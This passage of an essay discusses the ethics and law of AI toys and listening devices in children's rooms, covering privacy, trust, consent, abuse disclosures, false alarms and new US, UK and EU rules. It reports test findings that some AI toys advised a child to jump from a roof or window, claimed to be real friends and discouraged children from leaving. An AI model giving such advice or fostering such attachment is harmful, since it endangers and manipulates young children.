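Estimates of mood are a harder case. A child who mutters in a flat voice has not told anyone she is unhappy, even if software infers that she is. The committee lists emotional analytics among practices that can interfere with a child's freedom of thought, and encourages governments to prohibit such practices. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the robot maker Miko what its privacy policy meant by data on users' "emotional states".

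### The right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must preserve until the child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so in advance. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future. Applied to recordings, his idea gives this argument:

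1. Adults have a right to make certain choices about their own lives, including whom to tell about their past.
2. Other people must keep those choices open for a child until she can make them.
3. A permanent record of what she said at six closes some of them.

It follows that nobody should keep such a record.

Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* shows that Feinberg's right has weaker support than many writers on medical ethics assume. Feinberg's example of cutting off an infant's legs does not show that she has a separate right held in trust, because the act also violates her present right not to be injured. Millum also finds a gap in Feinberg's reasoning from autonomy. It will be wrong for others to make certain choices for the child once she is an adult, but it does not follow that it is wrong now. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides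 at the time. If a man agrees to lend his pen today, borrowing it respects his autonomy even if he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow.

The scope of the right is also hard to define. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many open options as possible, but every upbringing closes some, since a child can't spend the same hour practising piano and playing chess. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible. But Feinberg gave no method for deciding which options belong in that range, so a toy company can't use the right to determine how long to keep a recording.

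The case against keeping recordings holds even if children have no right to an open future. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of that right rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. A girl has an ordinary interest in strangers not hearing recordings of her childhood tantrums once she is 25. She also has an interest while she is still a child. Policy Horizons Canada's *Data collected about children could reshape their lives in the present* (2025) says that healthy development involves making mistakes "without severe and lasting consequences". Nobody knows how often childhood recordings will harm people as adults, because the devices are too new. But families lose very little by deleting most recordings, so even a small risk is a good reason to delete them.

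Feinberg's theory also supports intervention when a child needs protection more urgently than an open future, such as when she is choking. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) recounts that, alongside rights-in-trust, he recognised dependency rights to "food, clothing, shelter, care, and protection".

### Chances to be trusted

Rooney (2010), in *Trusting children*, makes a different argument, which would apply even if no company ever leaked or misused a recording. Trust, in this account, includes relying on someone's good will. It also includes expressing confidence in a child for her own benefit, as when a father says, "I trust you to climb that tree safely." The argument runs as follows:

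1. Children become competent and trustworthy partly because others trust them with things they might get wrong.
2. To trust someone is to give up some control over what she does.
3. Surveillance takes that control back.

Routine surveillance therefore deprives children of chances to be trusted.

Rooney gives the example of a child who stays away from a swimming pool where a camera would set off an alarm. Nobody can tell whether she understood her responsibility or only feared detection. A similar problem arises at bedtime if a girl promises to stop talking to her toy at eight and the toy sends her father a usage report. He learns whether she stopped, but she loses the chance to show that she would have stopped without the report.

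Rooney's argument is philosophical, and Rooney did not measure whether monitored children grow up less trustworthy. The argument is overstated if it treats monitoring as all or nothing. A boy whose watch reports his location still decides whether to share his snack or climb the fence, and his parents may let him go to the park only because he wears it. Rooney accepts that such arrangements can still allow for trust.

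Secret monitoring is a puzzle for this view, because a girl who does not know that her toy reports to her father can still keep her promise for its own sake and still feel trusted. Rooney still considers secret monitoring more damaging than open monitoring, because it involves deception and destroys the basis of trust if the girl finds out. That is persuasive, but it means that the harm comes partly from the deception and not only from lost opportunities.

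The argument also applies less to very young children. A baby cannot take responsibility for her own breathing, and Rooney agrees that adults should hold a two-year-old's hand near a busy road. Rooney objects to constant monitoring "just in case" and recommends involving children in decisions about any monitoring that a real risk justifies.

Automatic reports also take away a child's choice about whether to confide. *Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation*, which draws on interviews in nine countries, reports that children held back from telling parents about sensitive matters partly because they feared the reaction or the loss of trust they had earned. A toy that tells the parents anyway doesn't give the child any reason to be less afraid.

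### What a parent can consent to

Companies usually answer objections about privacy by pointing to the parents' consent. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) quotes Curio as saying that its products have "parent permission and control at the center". The argument against relying on this is:

1. Consent justifies only what the person giving it has authority to allow.
2. A parent's authority over a child's privacy shrinks as the child grows, and it never covered the child's friends.

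A mother's agreement when her daughter was a baby therefore does not justify a device that listens to the girl and her friend nine years later.

Somebody still has to decide for a four-year-old, who cannot assess a privacy policy. Bagattini contrasts two philosophers on how far adults may decide for children. Harry Brighouse holds that adults should listen to a child's wishes as evidence about her interests and then decide for her. Kalle Grill replies that the reasons for respecting a wish are the same at any age, though they may carry less weight for a child, so something of moral value is lost when adults override her, even if they are right to do so. On Grill's view, a father who keeps the toy switched on against his daughter's wishes owes her at least an explanation.

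Bagattini's own answer draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, whether or not that person uses it. On this view, parents may interfere with a child's privacy if they do so openly and proportionately and the child can challenge the decision. Bagattini developed this view for social media and admits that a child filling in a feedback form has no real check on anyone's power. An off switch on a toy is a more practical check, if the child can reach it and her parents agree to respect it.

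The same switch is the best answer for visitors. Collecting consent from every friend's parents would be tiresome, and a note on the door would not help a child who cannot read. But a bystander's claim not to be overheard cannot be absolute. A neighbour may overhear a quarrel through the wall without wronging anyone, and a visiting child who chokes needs the alarm as much as the child who lives there.

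### Rescue and comfort

According to the argument for rescue, anyone who can save a child from serious harm with little sacrifice ought to do so. A device beside the child's bed may be able to call for help when no adult is awake, so its maker should design it to do that.

This is a strong reason to use a reliable detector, but it cannot justify unlimited sensing, because the same reasoning would require a microphone in every bedroom. It also depends on the device recognising danger. A Common Sense Media tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window". It would need to improve before parents should rely on it in an emergency.

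When a child wakes frightened at two in the morning, a familiar song from the device could help her back to sleep, and silence could leave her more afraid. But the device may also make her less likely to call out to her father, who could find out what is wrong. The committee states that digital devices should not substitute for in-person interaction between children and caregivers. Current toys are also unreliable at comforting children, as Gabbo's reply to "I'm sad" showed. When Common Sense Media's testers said they were hurt or scared, some toys suggested a trusted adult, others treated this as a game, and others refused to engage. A sensible compromise would be for the device to play the song when she asks and offer to wake her father.

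### When a child discloses abuse

A child may tell a toy about abuse because she has no adult she dares to tell. If the maker does nothing, the abuse may continue. This seems a strong reason to report it, but most AI toys can send a report only to their maker or to the parent dashboard, and a parent may be the abuser.

The committee recognises that parents can threaten a child's safety and that protecting the child's privacy may then be vital. It warns that careless monitoring may stop a child from reaching a helpline, and it would exempt counselling services from any requirement for parental consent. Any law that requires automatic alerts to parents conflicts with these positions.

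A toy is also poorly suited to questioning a child about abuse. Specialists who do this learn to ask open questions, because a leading question can change what a child says and weaken her evidence in court. A language model that tends to agree with users could easily produce leading questions. Mistaken reports also do harm, because an investigation can frighten a family in which no abuse happened.

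Companies report little about how they handle disclosures. Miko's *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI* describes filters, replacements for unsafe replies and usage reports, but no procedure for a child who says someone is hurting her. Curio encourages parents to "monitor conversations", according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Monitoring could alert a good parent, but it could also warn an abusive one. Bondu flags some statements for parents. OpenAI went further when it introduced parental controls for teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in September 2025. It said trained staff would review signs of acute distress and contact parents who had not opted out, and that it was working out when to involve emergency services.

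Some toys have no identifiable maker. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a BBC test, an AI plush toy for children aged three answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm, and nobody could find out who made it. The message was a false alarm, but if the crisis had been real, there would have been no company to ask what happened next.

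Secure storage matters here too. Miko says it saves no voice recordings, but staff working for Blackburn and Blumenthal found what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies, from thousands of conversations, open to the public. Both can be true, because the replies are not the child's voice. But a reply such as "I'm sorry your uncle hurt you" would reveal what the child had disclosed just as well as a recording of the child.

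### Children who need a device to listen

A silent device is useless to some disabled children. A child who cannot press a button or pronounce a wake word may need a device that listens continuously in order to turn on a light, and a child with seizures may need a monitor long after other children have stopped using one. The committee calls on governments to ensure access to affordable assistive technology and to involve disabled children in designing it. Banning continuous listening in every toy and speaker would make that access harder to provide.

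The committee also warns that prejudice can lead adults to overprotect disabled children. If a boy needs a microphone to control his room, the maker can provide one without also producing a transcript for his mother, who doesn't need to read what he says there. Speech is also not always the right form of help, since a deaf child needs an alarm that flashes or vibrates.

### Calm technology

In the mid-1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto proposed calm technology as a way for devices to inform people without interrupting them. Calm technology moves easily between the periphery and the centre of a person's attention, as the sound of an engine does when a driver hardly notices it until it changes. Their best-known example was a plastic string that hung from a small motor in an office ceiling and twitched with the traffic on the computer network. People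 nearby could see and hear how busy the network was without looking at a screen.

A designer could apply this to a child's room. At bedtime, a lamp could dim gradually instead of a device speaking three reminders, as Amazon's Sleep Studio does now. If a baby was restless, a small light could glow in the kitchen, and an alarm would sound only for a cry of pain. The child would keep playing or sleeping while the adult decided whether to act.

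Calm technology solves the problem of interruption but not the problem of privacy, because a device can record everything without interrupting anyone. The two aims even conflict, since a microphone that fades into the background is pleasant to live with but easy to forget, and a child who wants to keep a secret needs to notice it. A physical cover that visibly closes over the microphone might serve both aims, because it needs no attention until the child wants to check it.

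Other researchers have studied when a machine should take the initiative. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described software that read an email and estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar, depending on that probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In 2020 Narae Cha and colleagues put speakers in Korean student rooms that asked residents whether it was a good time to talk. Their answers depended on how busy they were, their mood, and whether they were coming or going. Both projects involved adults, who can refuse an interruption more easily than a four-year-old can.

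### A worked example of false alarms

Horvitz's approach helps explain why an accurate emergency detector can still be wrong nearly every time it speaks. The numbers that follow are an invented illustration. Suppose a device checks a bedroom in one-hour intervals, and an emergency occurs in 1 of every 10,000. The detector catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary hours. A million hours would contain 100 emergencies, of which it catches 95, and 999,900 ordinary hours, of which it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

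$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

The family would get a false alarm about every four days and face a real emergency about every 14 months.

A parent might well get out of bed for a 1% chance that a child is choking. Let $M$ be the harm that an alarm prevents in a real emergency and $I$ the harm of one needless interruption. The alarms do more good than harm when

$$95M > 9{,}999I, \quad \text{or} \quad M > 105I.$$

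The device should speak if missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, but stay silent if missing the problem is only ten times as bad, as it might be for a bumped knee.

The harm an interruption does depends on how the device interrupts. Asking "Are you all right?" does little harm, while calling an ambulance for a child who was imitating a seal does a great deal. If the call is 1,000 times as harmful as the question, the emergency has to be about 105,000 times as harmful as the question to justify calling. The device should therefore ask first and call only if the answer, or the lack of one, points to danger.

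A second check helps enormously. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the share of real alarms rises to

$$\frac{0.95^2 \times 100}{0.95^2 \times 100 + 0.01^2 \times 999{,}900} \approx 47\%,$$

though the device now catches only about 90 of the 100 emergencies. In practice the mistakes would not be fully independent, because a hospital drama on television could fool both checks.

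In 2019, Justin Chan and colleagues at the University of Washington trained software to recognise the gasping that often accompanies cardiac arrest. In recordings of people sleeping at home, it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of 2.5-second clips, or roughly three false alarms an hour. The false alarms disappeared when the software waited for several gasps at the typical spacing before raising an alarm. The software was for adults, and a device listening for a choking child may not have time to wait for repeated sounds.

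The calculation also assumes that parents respond. If a father has learned to ignore four alarms in five, and the ignored ones still wake him, $M$ has to be more than 500 times $I$ for the alarms to be worthwhile.

### Six scenes

The arguments agree most about keeping. Privacy, the child's later interests and her chance to be trusted all favour deleting what a device hears, and rescue seldom requires storage, because an alarm needs only the last few seconds of sound. They divide over reporting, where a parent's duty to protect a child competes with her privacy, and over speaking, where comfort competes with undisturbed play. Applied to a child of about seven, they suggest these defaults:

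| Scene | Sensing | Keeping | Speaking | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She talks to herself | Wake word only | No | No | No |
| She says "I'm sad" to nobody | Wake word only | No | No | No |
| She quarrels with her brother | Wake word only | No | No | No |
| She makes choking sounds | Yes, on the device | Until help arrives | Yes | Yes, at once |
| She tells the device about abuse | Yes, she is addressing it | Her exact words, under tight control | Briefly | To a trained person, not automatically to her parents |
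| A friend visits | Off, unless someone needs it for safety | No | No | Only in an emergency |

When she talks to herself, nothing supports intervention, since an answer would interrupt her and a transcript would be easy to misread.

"I'm sad" is the hardest of the six to decide. A kind adult in the room would respond, and the mother Winnicott describes would have noticed before the child spoke. But a device can pick up the remark only by interpreting everything the child says, and seven-year-olds also say "I'm sad" when they are speaking for their dolls. If she says it to the device, the case for responding is stronger, and the device can acknowledge what she said and suggest telling someone she trusts.

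The two children in the quarrel may learn something by settling it themselves, and a device that misses an ordinary argument does little harm. It would be worse for the device to keep a recording than to speak, because parents would soon want to play the recording back to find out who started the quarrel, and the children would learn to argue with the recording in mind.

When a child is choking, nearly every consideration favors the device intervening. Her privacy matters little for those few minutes, and she cannot call for help. Software can also listen for choking without interpreting words, so parents can have this protection without a transcript of everything else.

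If a child tells a toy about abuse, the toy should keep her exact words because they may later protect her. This is an exception to the agreement that toys should not keep what children say. The toy should thank her for telling it, avoid asking for details and tell her how to reach a helpline. A trained person should then decide whether to contact child protection services, so the company must employ such people and know which country the child is in. A company that cannot do this should not sell a toy that invites children to confide in it.

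The friend's visit is the easiest case, because someone can switch the device off before she arrives. If the girl who lives there needs a seizure monitor, the monitor can stay on, and her parents can tell the friend what it is for.

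## Rules on sale and design

Companies can ignore ethical arguments about when a device should stay silent unless a legislature or a large retailer turns them into conditions of sale. In the autumn of 2026, California, New York and Amazon each set conditions for selling AI toys, mostly about what a toy says to a child. An older British code does more to limit what a device collects while nobody is using it.

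### California's ban on chatbot toys

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026. From January 1, 2027 until January 1, 2031, nobody may make, sell or hold for sale a toy that includes a companion chatbot. Families may keep the toys they already own, unlike the German owners of My Friend Cayla.

The ban's scope depends on two definitions in the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for children under 16 to play with.

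The chatbot definition excludes customer-service bots, bots that talk only about a video game, and some smart speakers. A speaker is excluded only if it is a stand-alone device that works as a voice assistant, does not sustain a relationship across interactions, and does not produce output likely to stir the user's emotions.

SB 867's ban clearly covers a plush AI toy such as Bondu, which told a tester "I'm real as your friend". The ban applies even when the toy is silent, because it depends on what the toy includes, not on what it is doing. SB 867 therefore removes some passive listening from children's rooms, but only as a side effect. A bear that recorded a child all day and sent the audio to her parents would remain legal under this statute if it did not hold conversations.

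It isn't clear that a manufacturer could avoid the ban by making a toy that doesn't remember the child from one day to the next. The word "including" could mean that a chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship to fall under the ban, or only that sustaining one is one way of meeting social needs.

A child's smart speaker is harder to classify. Amazon sells the children's Echo Dot with a library of games and stories, so a court might decide that the company markets it for play. Even then, a speaker that sets timers and plays songs should qualify for the exclusion, though one that remembers what a girl told it yesterday and asks how her test went might not. A bedtime story is also likely to stir a child's emotions, so very few children's speakers would qualify if a court read the condition that literally. A speaker that lost the exclusion would still be illegal only if it met both main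 definitions.

SB 867 does not affect a silent nursery camera, regardless of what it records or the child's age, because the camera is neither a toy nor a chatbot.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of SB 867 argue that AI toys reached the market before safeguards were in place. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to hold toy software to the same standards that already protect children from toxic substances and choking hazards, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

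The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), a staff analysis for a June hearing, gives the fullest account of both sides. In it, the advocacy group Children Now argues that young children tend to think conversational AI has human knowledge and authority, and so may follow bad advice. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics adds that companies design these products to simulate emotional attachment, and that children should not be the testing ground for them.

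The analysis also notes that three of the four toys PIRG examined in 2025 relied on some version of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly. A toy company can therefore build a model into a toy for a three-year-old, who could not open an account with the model's developer.

Much of the analysis, however, concerns teenagers who died or came to harm after long conversations with chatbots on phones and computers. Those cases are a good reason to worry about the technology, but they are weak evidence about how AI toys affect young children. Research on the toys mostly shows that they say inappropriate things and play badly. It has not established lasting harm, and supporters are in effect arguing that companies should have to show their toys are safe before selling them to children.

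The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls exactly like one with none, so manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety. Kumma's improvement after PIRG's first test gives this argument some support, because FoloToy fixed a product it wanted to keep selling. The Alilo bunny, which failed twice, shows the incentive does not always work. Companies can also keep selling in other states, where groups like PIRG can still test their toys.

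Reason Foundation also objects that a ban only postpones the problem, since lawmakers will still have to decide in 2031 what a safe AI toy is. This seems the strongest objection. Padilla and Children Now both describe the ban's four years as time to get the rules right, but SB 867 does not order a study, set up a panel or require any agency to write standards.

The foundation's complaint about educational products applied better to an earlier draft. In March, when the foundation wrote that it feared the ban would include tutoring tools and learning platforms, the bill covered products for anyone under 18. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that legislators later lowered the age to 16. The final text also covers only physical products, so the ban does not apply to tutoring apps, but it does apply to a robot that teaches maths through play if the robot also acts as a friend. A reading companion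 that only asks questions about the story, like the agents that helped children in the dialogic reading experiments, could probably stay on sale. The statute makes no exception for toys that help disabled children.

Business groups raised narrower points. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague and would invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a product broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A parent whose child merely owned a banned toy might struggle to show an injury.

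### New York's three laws

New York followed on November 24 with a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. The ban covers online and physical shops, and violators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. It takes effect on February 22, 2027, after the holiday season.

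Like California's, this ban depends on the chatbot. But the original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have required state officials to report on the toys' risks and benefits within four years. The report was to cover emotional dependency, how many parents use parental controls, and data from the "passive recording of a child or other natural person", which would have included visiting friends. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026), omits this requirement, although the sponsor's announcement still promised that a task force would study the risks. Without the report, the objection about postponement applies to New York as well as California.

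A second New York law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on October 28, restricts chatbots for minors from January 1, 2027. Unless a company has established that a user is an adult, its chatbot may not ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions or make certain uses of personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before, according to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026). Few rules come closer to specifying when a machine must stay silent. A toy that asked a quiet child, however kindly, whether she was feeling sad would probably break the law.

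Hochul signed a law on baby monitors the same day. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires new internet-connected monitors to carry a warning label and have security features that keep out unauthorised viewers and listeners. It takes effect 90 days after signing, on January 26, 2027. The law covers devices that never speak, but it only restricts who else can watch or listen and doesn't stop the manufacturer from recording a child every night and keeping the video.

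The definition covers devices marketed exclusively for broadcasting sound or video of a child, and excludes security cameras and other multi-functional devices. A camera that also scores sleep and tracks speech might fall outside this definition, so the products that collect the most data could have the best argument for exemption. Penalties are also small, at up to $250 for a first violation and $500 after that.

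*How baby monitors became another battleground over kids and tech* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Nanit's chief executive, Anushka Salinas, supports the law and thinks it could drive some cheap, insecure monitors off the market. She may be right about those products. Nanit's own monitor costs about $300, so the company would also benefit from losing cheaper competitors.

### Alerts to parents in California

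Newsom signed SB 1119 on the same day as the toy ban. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its main duties take effect on July 1, 2027, and apply to companion chatbots that children under 18 can use.

Once a company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis helpline, or do both, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* lists notice to a parent among the law's requirements in such cases, but a company that provides the helpline connection need not tell the parents.

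If the company chooses to notify a parent, it must also tell the child, and it may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to her. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a stricter draft from late June would have required notifying parents by default within 12 hours of signs that a child might suffer any of several kinds of harm. The final version is better for a child whose parent is dangerous, but a child whose parents would have helped is worse off because they may not find out.

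Under a separate duty, a company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the chatbot conversations must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years. This provision does not repeat the exception for dangerous parents. The law creates no duty to report abuse, though it allows a chatbot to give children information about it.

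SB 1119 covers voice devices as well as text. It takes its definition of a companion chatbot from the same part of California law as the toy ban, and that definition doesn't require a screen or keyboard. The speaker exclusion also applies. If a 12-year-old tells an ordinary voice assistant that she wants to hurt herself, SB 1119 requires nothing of the assistant's maker, as long as the assistant does not in fact sustain a relationship or stir emotions. No company has to listen for a child who is crying in the same room but not speaking to the device.

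California is banning new AI toys until 2031, so the law will at first matter mainly for apps and for toys bought before the ban whose makers still run the servers. The helpline option could be awkward to build into a plush toy without a screen, because the toy would have to place the call itself.

Several other duties would change how such a toy talks. Its maker must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery. This would rule out much of what Miko 3 told PIRG's researchers in 2025 when they tried to leave. By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications are off unless a parent turns them on, but it is unclear whether a spoken prompt from a toy on a shelf counts as one.

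The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default. The June draft would have had chatbots erase conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. The final version only stops the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones, so the company could still have a record of a secret that a child told her toy.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the bill's duties too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately. Apparently in response, legislators exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most makers of AI toys.

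### The UK Children's Code

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. It took effect on September 2, 2020, and companies had a year to conform. It applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, which carries large fines, though the code is not itself a statute.

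One of its 15 standards covers connected toys and devices. Under this standard, companies should avoid collecting personal data passively. If a device listens for a wake word, it should make clear when it is in that mode, and the company should not collect personal data during it. A light or similar sign should show when the device is recording. The connection or listening mode should be easy to switch off so that, where practicable, a child can keep playing with the toy as an ordinary toy.

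A wake-word speaker can meet these conditions except during false activations. A continuously listening toy such as Curio's Grok fits them much less well. Under the standard, companies should also plan for several users of different ages, including friends who play with a toy together. Most American rules don't cover visiting children.

Under another standard, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity or track her location should give her an obvious sign while this is happening. A watch that places a silent one-way call to a parent plainly conflicts with this standard, and a parent dashboard would need to remind the child that someone may read what she says.

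The code contains little about conversation, so a toy could handle a child's data correctly and still tell her every evening that it would be lonely without her. The code probably does not cover baby monitors, because the baby is not using the service, though ordinary data protection law still applies to the video.

### European toy and AI rules

The European Union treats an AI toy mainly as a product that might injure a child. Its new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on January 1, 2026, but does not apply until August 1, 2030. It covers products intended for play by children under 14. Manufacturers of connected toys will have to assess familiar hazards such as small parts, as well as risks to mental health (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*).

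This approach could reach further than California's. A manufacturer would have to consider whether a toy encourages dependence, and perhaps whether constant listening makes a child anxious, even if the toy seldom speaks. But there is so little evidence on these questions that a manufacturer could honestly report finding no proof of harm.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Parliament gives the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. The ban would cover a toy that dared a child to climb a bookcase, but probably not one that looked sad when the child left, because a few extra minutes of play are not significant harm. A silent speaker that made a child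 a little self-conscious would be even less likely to be covered.

The Act also treats some toys as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, human oversight and automatic logs. A toy is high-risk if the AI is the toy itself or a safety component of it, and if toy law also requires an outside body to check the product. Manufacturers can often avoid an outside check by following official standards, so many AI toys may never count as high-risk. For those that do, the logs create a tension with privacy because a company could use the duty as a reason to keep more than it should, even though the logs need not contain the child's words. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest.

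The EU rules most relevant to a silent nursery camera are those on radio equipment. Since August 1, 2025, they have required internet-connected toys and childcare devices, including baby monitors, to have safeguards for personal data and privacy. They are broader than New York's monitor law, but both cover how the device is built rather than whether it should be filming.

The table lists the rules by the date on which they start to apply.

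| Rule | Applies from | Acts it mainly governs | Does it reach a device that is merely present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | September 2, 2021, after a transition year | Sensing, keeping, reporting | Yes, if children are likely to use it |
| EU ban on exploiting age | February 2, 2025 | Speaking | Hardly ever |
| EU radio equipment rules | August 1, 2025 | Keeping, reporting | Yes, through security and privacy safeguards |
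| California SB 867 | January 1, 2027 | Speaking | Only if it is a toy with a chatbot |
| New York chatbot law | January 1, 2027 | Speaking, use of earlier conversations | No |
| New York monitor law | January 26, 2027 | Reporting to strangers | Yes, if sold only as a monitor |
| New York toy ban | February 22, 2027 | Speaking | Only if it is a toy with a chatbot |
| California SB 1119 | July 1, 2027 | Speaking, keeping, reporting | No |
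| EU high-risk duties for toys | August 2, 2027, or up to a year later | Depends on the toy's risks | Possibly |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | August 1, 2030 | Any act that endangers health | Possibly, if it is a toy |

### What the shops did

Retailers acted before any of the state bans took effect. On November 23, 2026, the advocacy groups Fairplay, Set@16 and Alliance 4 Children, with more than 150 other organisations and experts, asked Amazon and eBay in a letter to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). PIRG had published its latest tests earlier that month.

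By December 2, Amazon was removing AI toys from brands it had not approved. According to Constantin, approved brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, get parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and data. These conditions cover what the toy says and what data the company keeps, but none specifically addresses toys that listen continuously or visiting children whose parents haven't consented.

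Fairplay's list of the brands removed includes Miko, Curio, Ropet and Alilo. Rachel Franz, a programme director there, said that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks", and AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. Children can talk to those just as easily. Amazon's own Echo speakers for children presumably don't count as AI toys either, so the conditions it sets for other firms' talking devices may not apply to its own.

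Under Amazon's rule, approved brands could return, except in California, where Amazon said it would not sell these toys once the state's ban applied, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Franz wants Amazon to make the approval process public and involve child development experts. This is reasonable because parents can't tell whether approval means someone tested the toy for an hour or only read its privacy policy.

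Other retailers have done less, or acted less visibly. Franz said eBay had not taken similar action by December 3. Walmart said it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements.

Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with the state laws. It describes its product as an educational robot with safety at its core, and says it outperforms leading general-purpose AI models on its own child-safety benchmarks. Outsiders can't check those benchmarks, and outperforming general-purpose models is a weak test of safety because their developers did not build them for five-year-olds. Findings from PIRG, a critic of Miko, are better evidence. Miko says PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails, and PIRG's researchers found that Miko 3 protested less than before when they ended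 a conversation.

They also found that a parent can switch off Miko 3's chatbot entirely. California's ban, SB 867, covers any toy that includes a companion chatbot, so a switch may not be enough to keep the robot on sale there. Miko could sell a version without the chatbot, and the ban would not apply to it, even if it kept the microphone and optional facial recognition.
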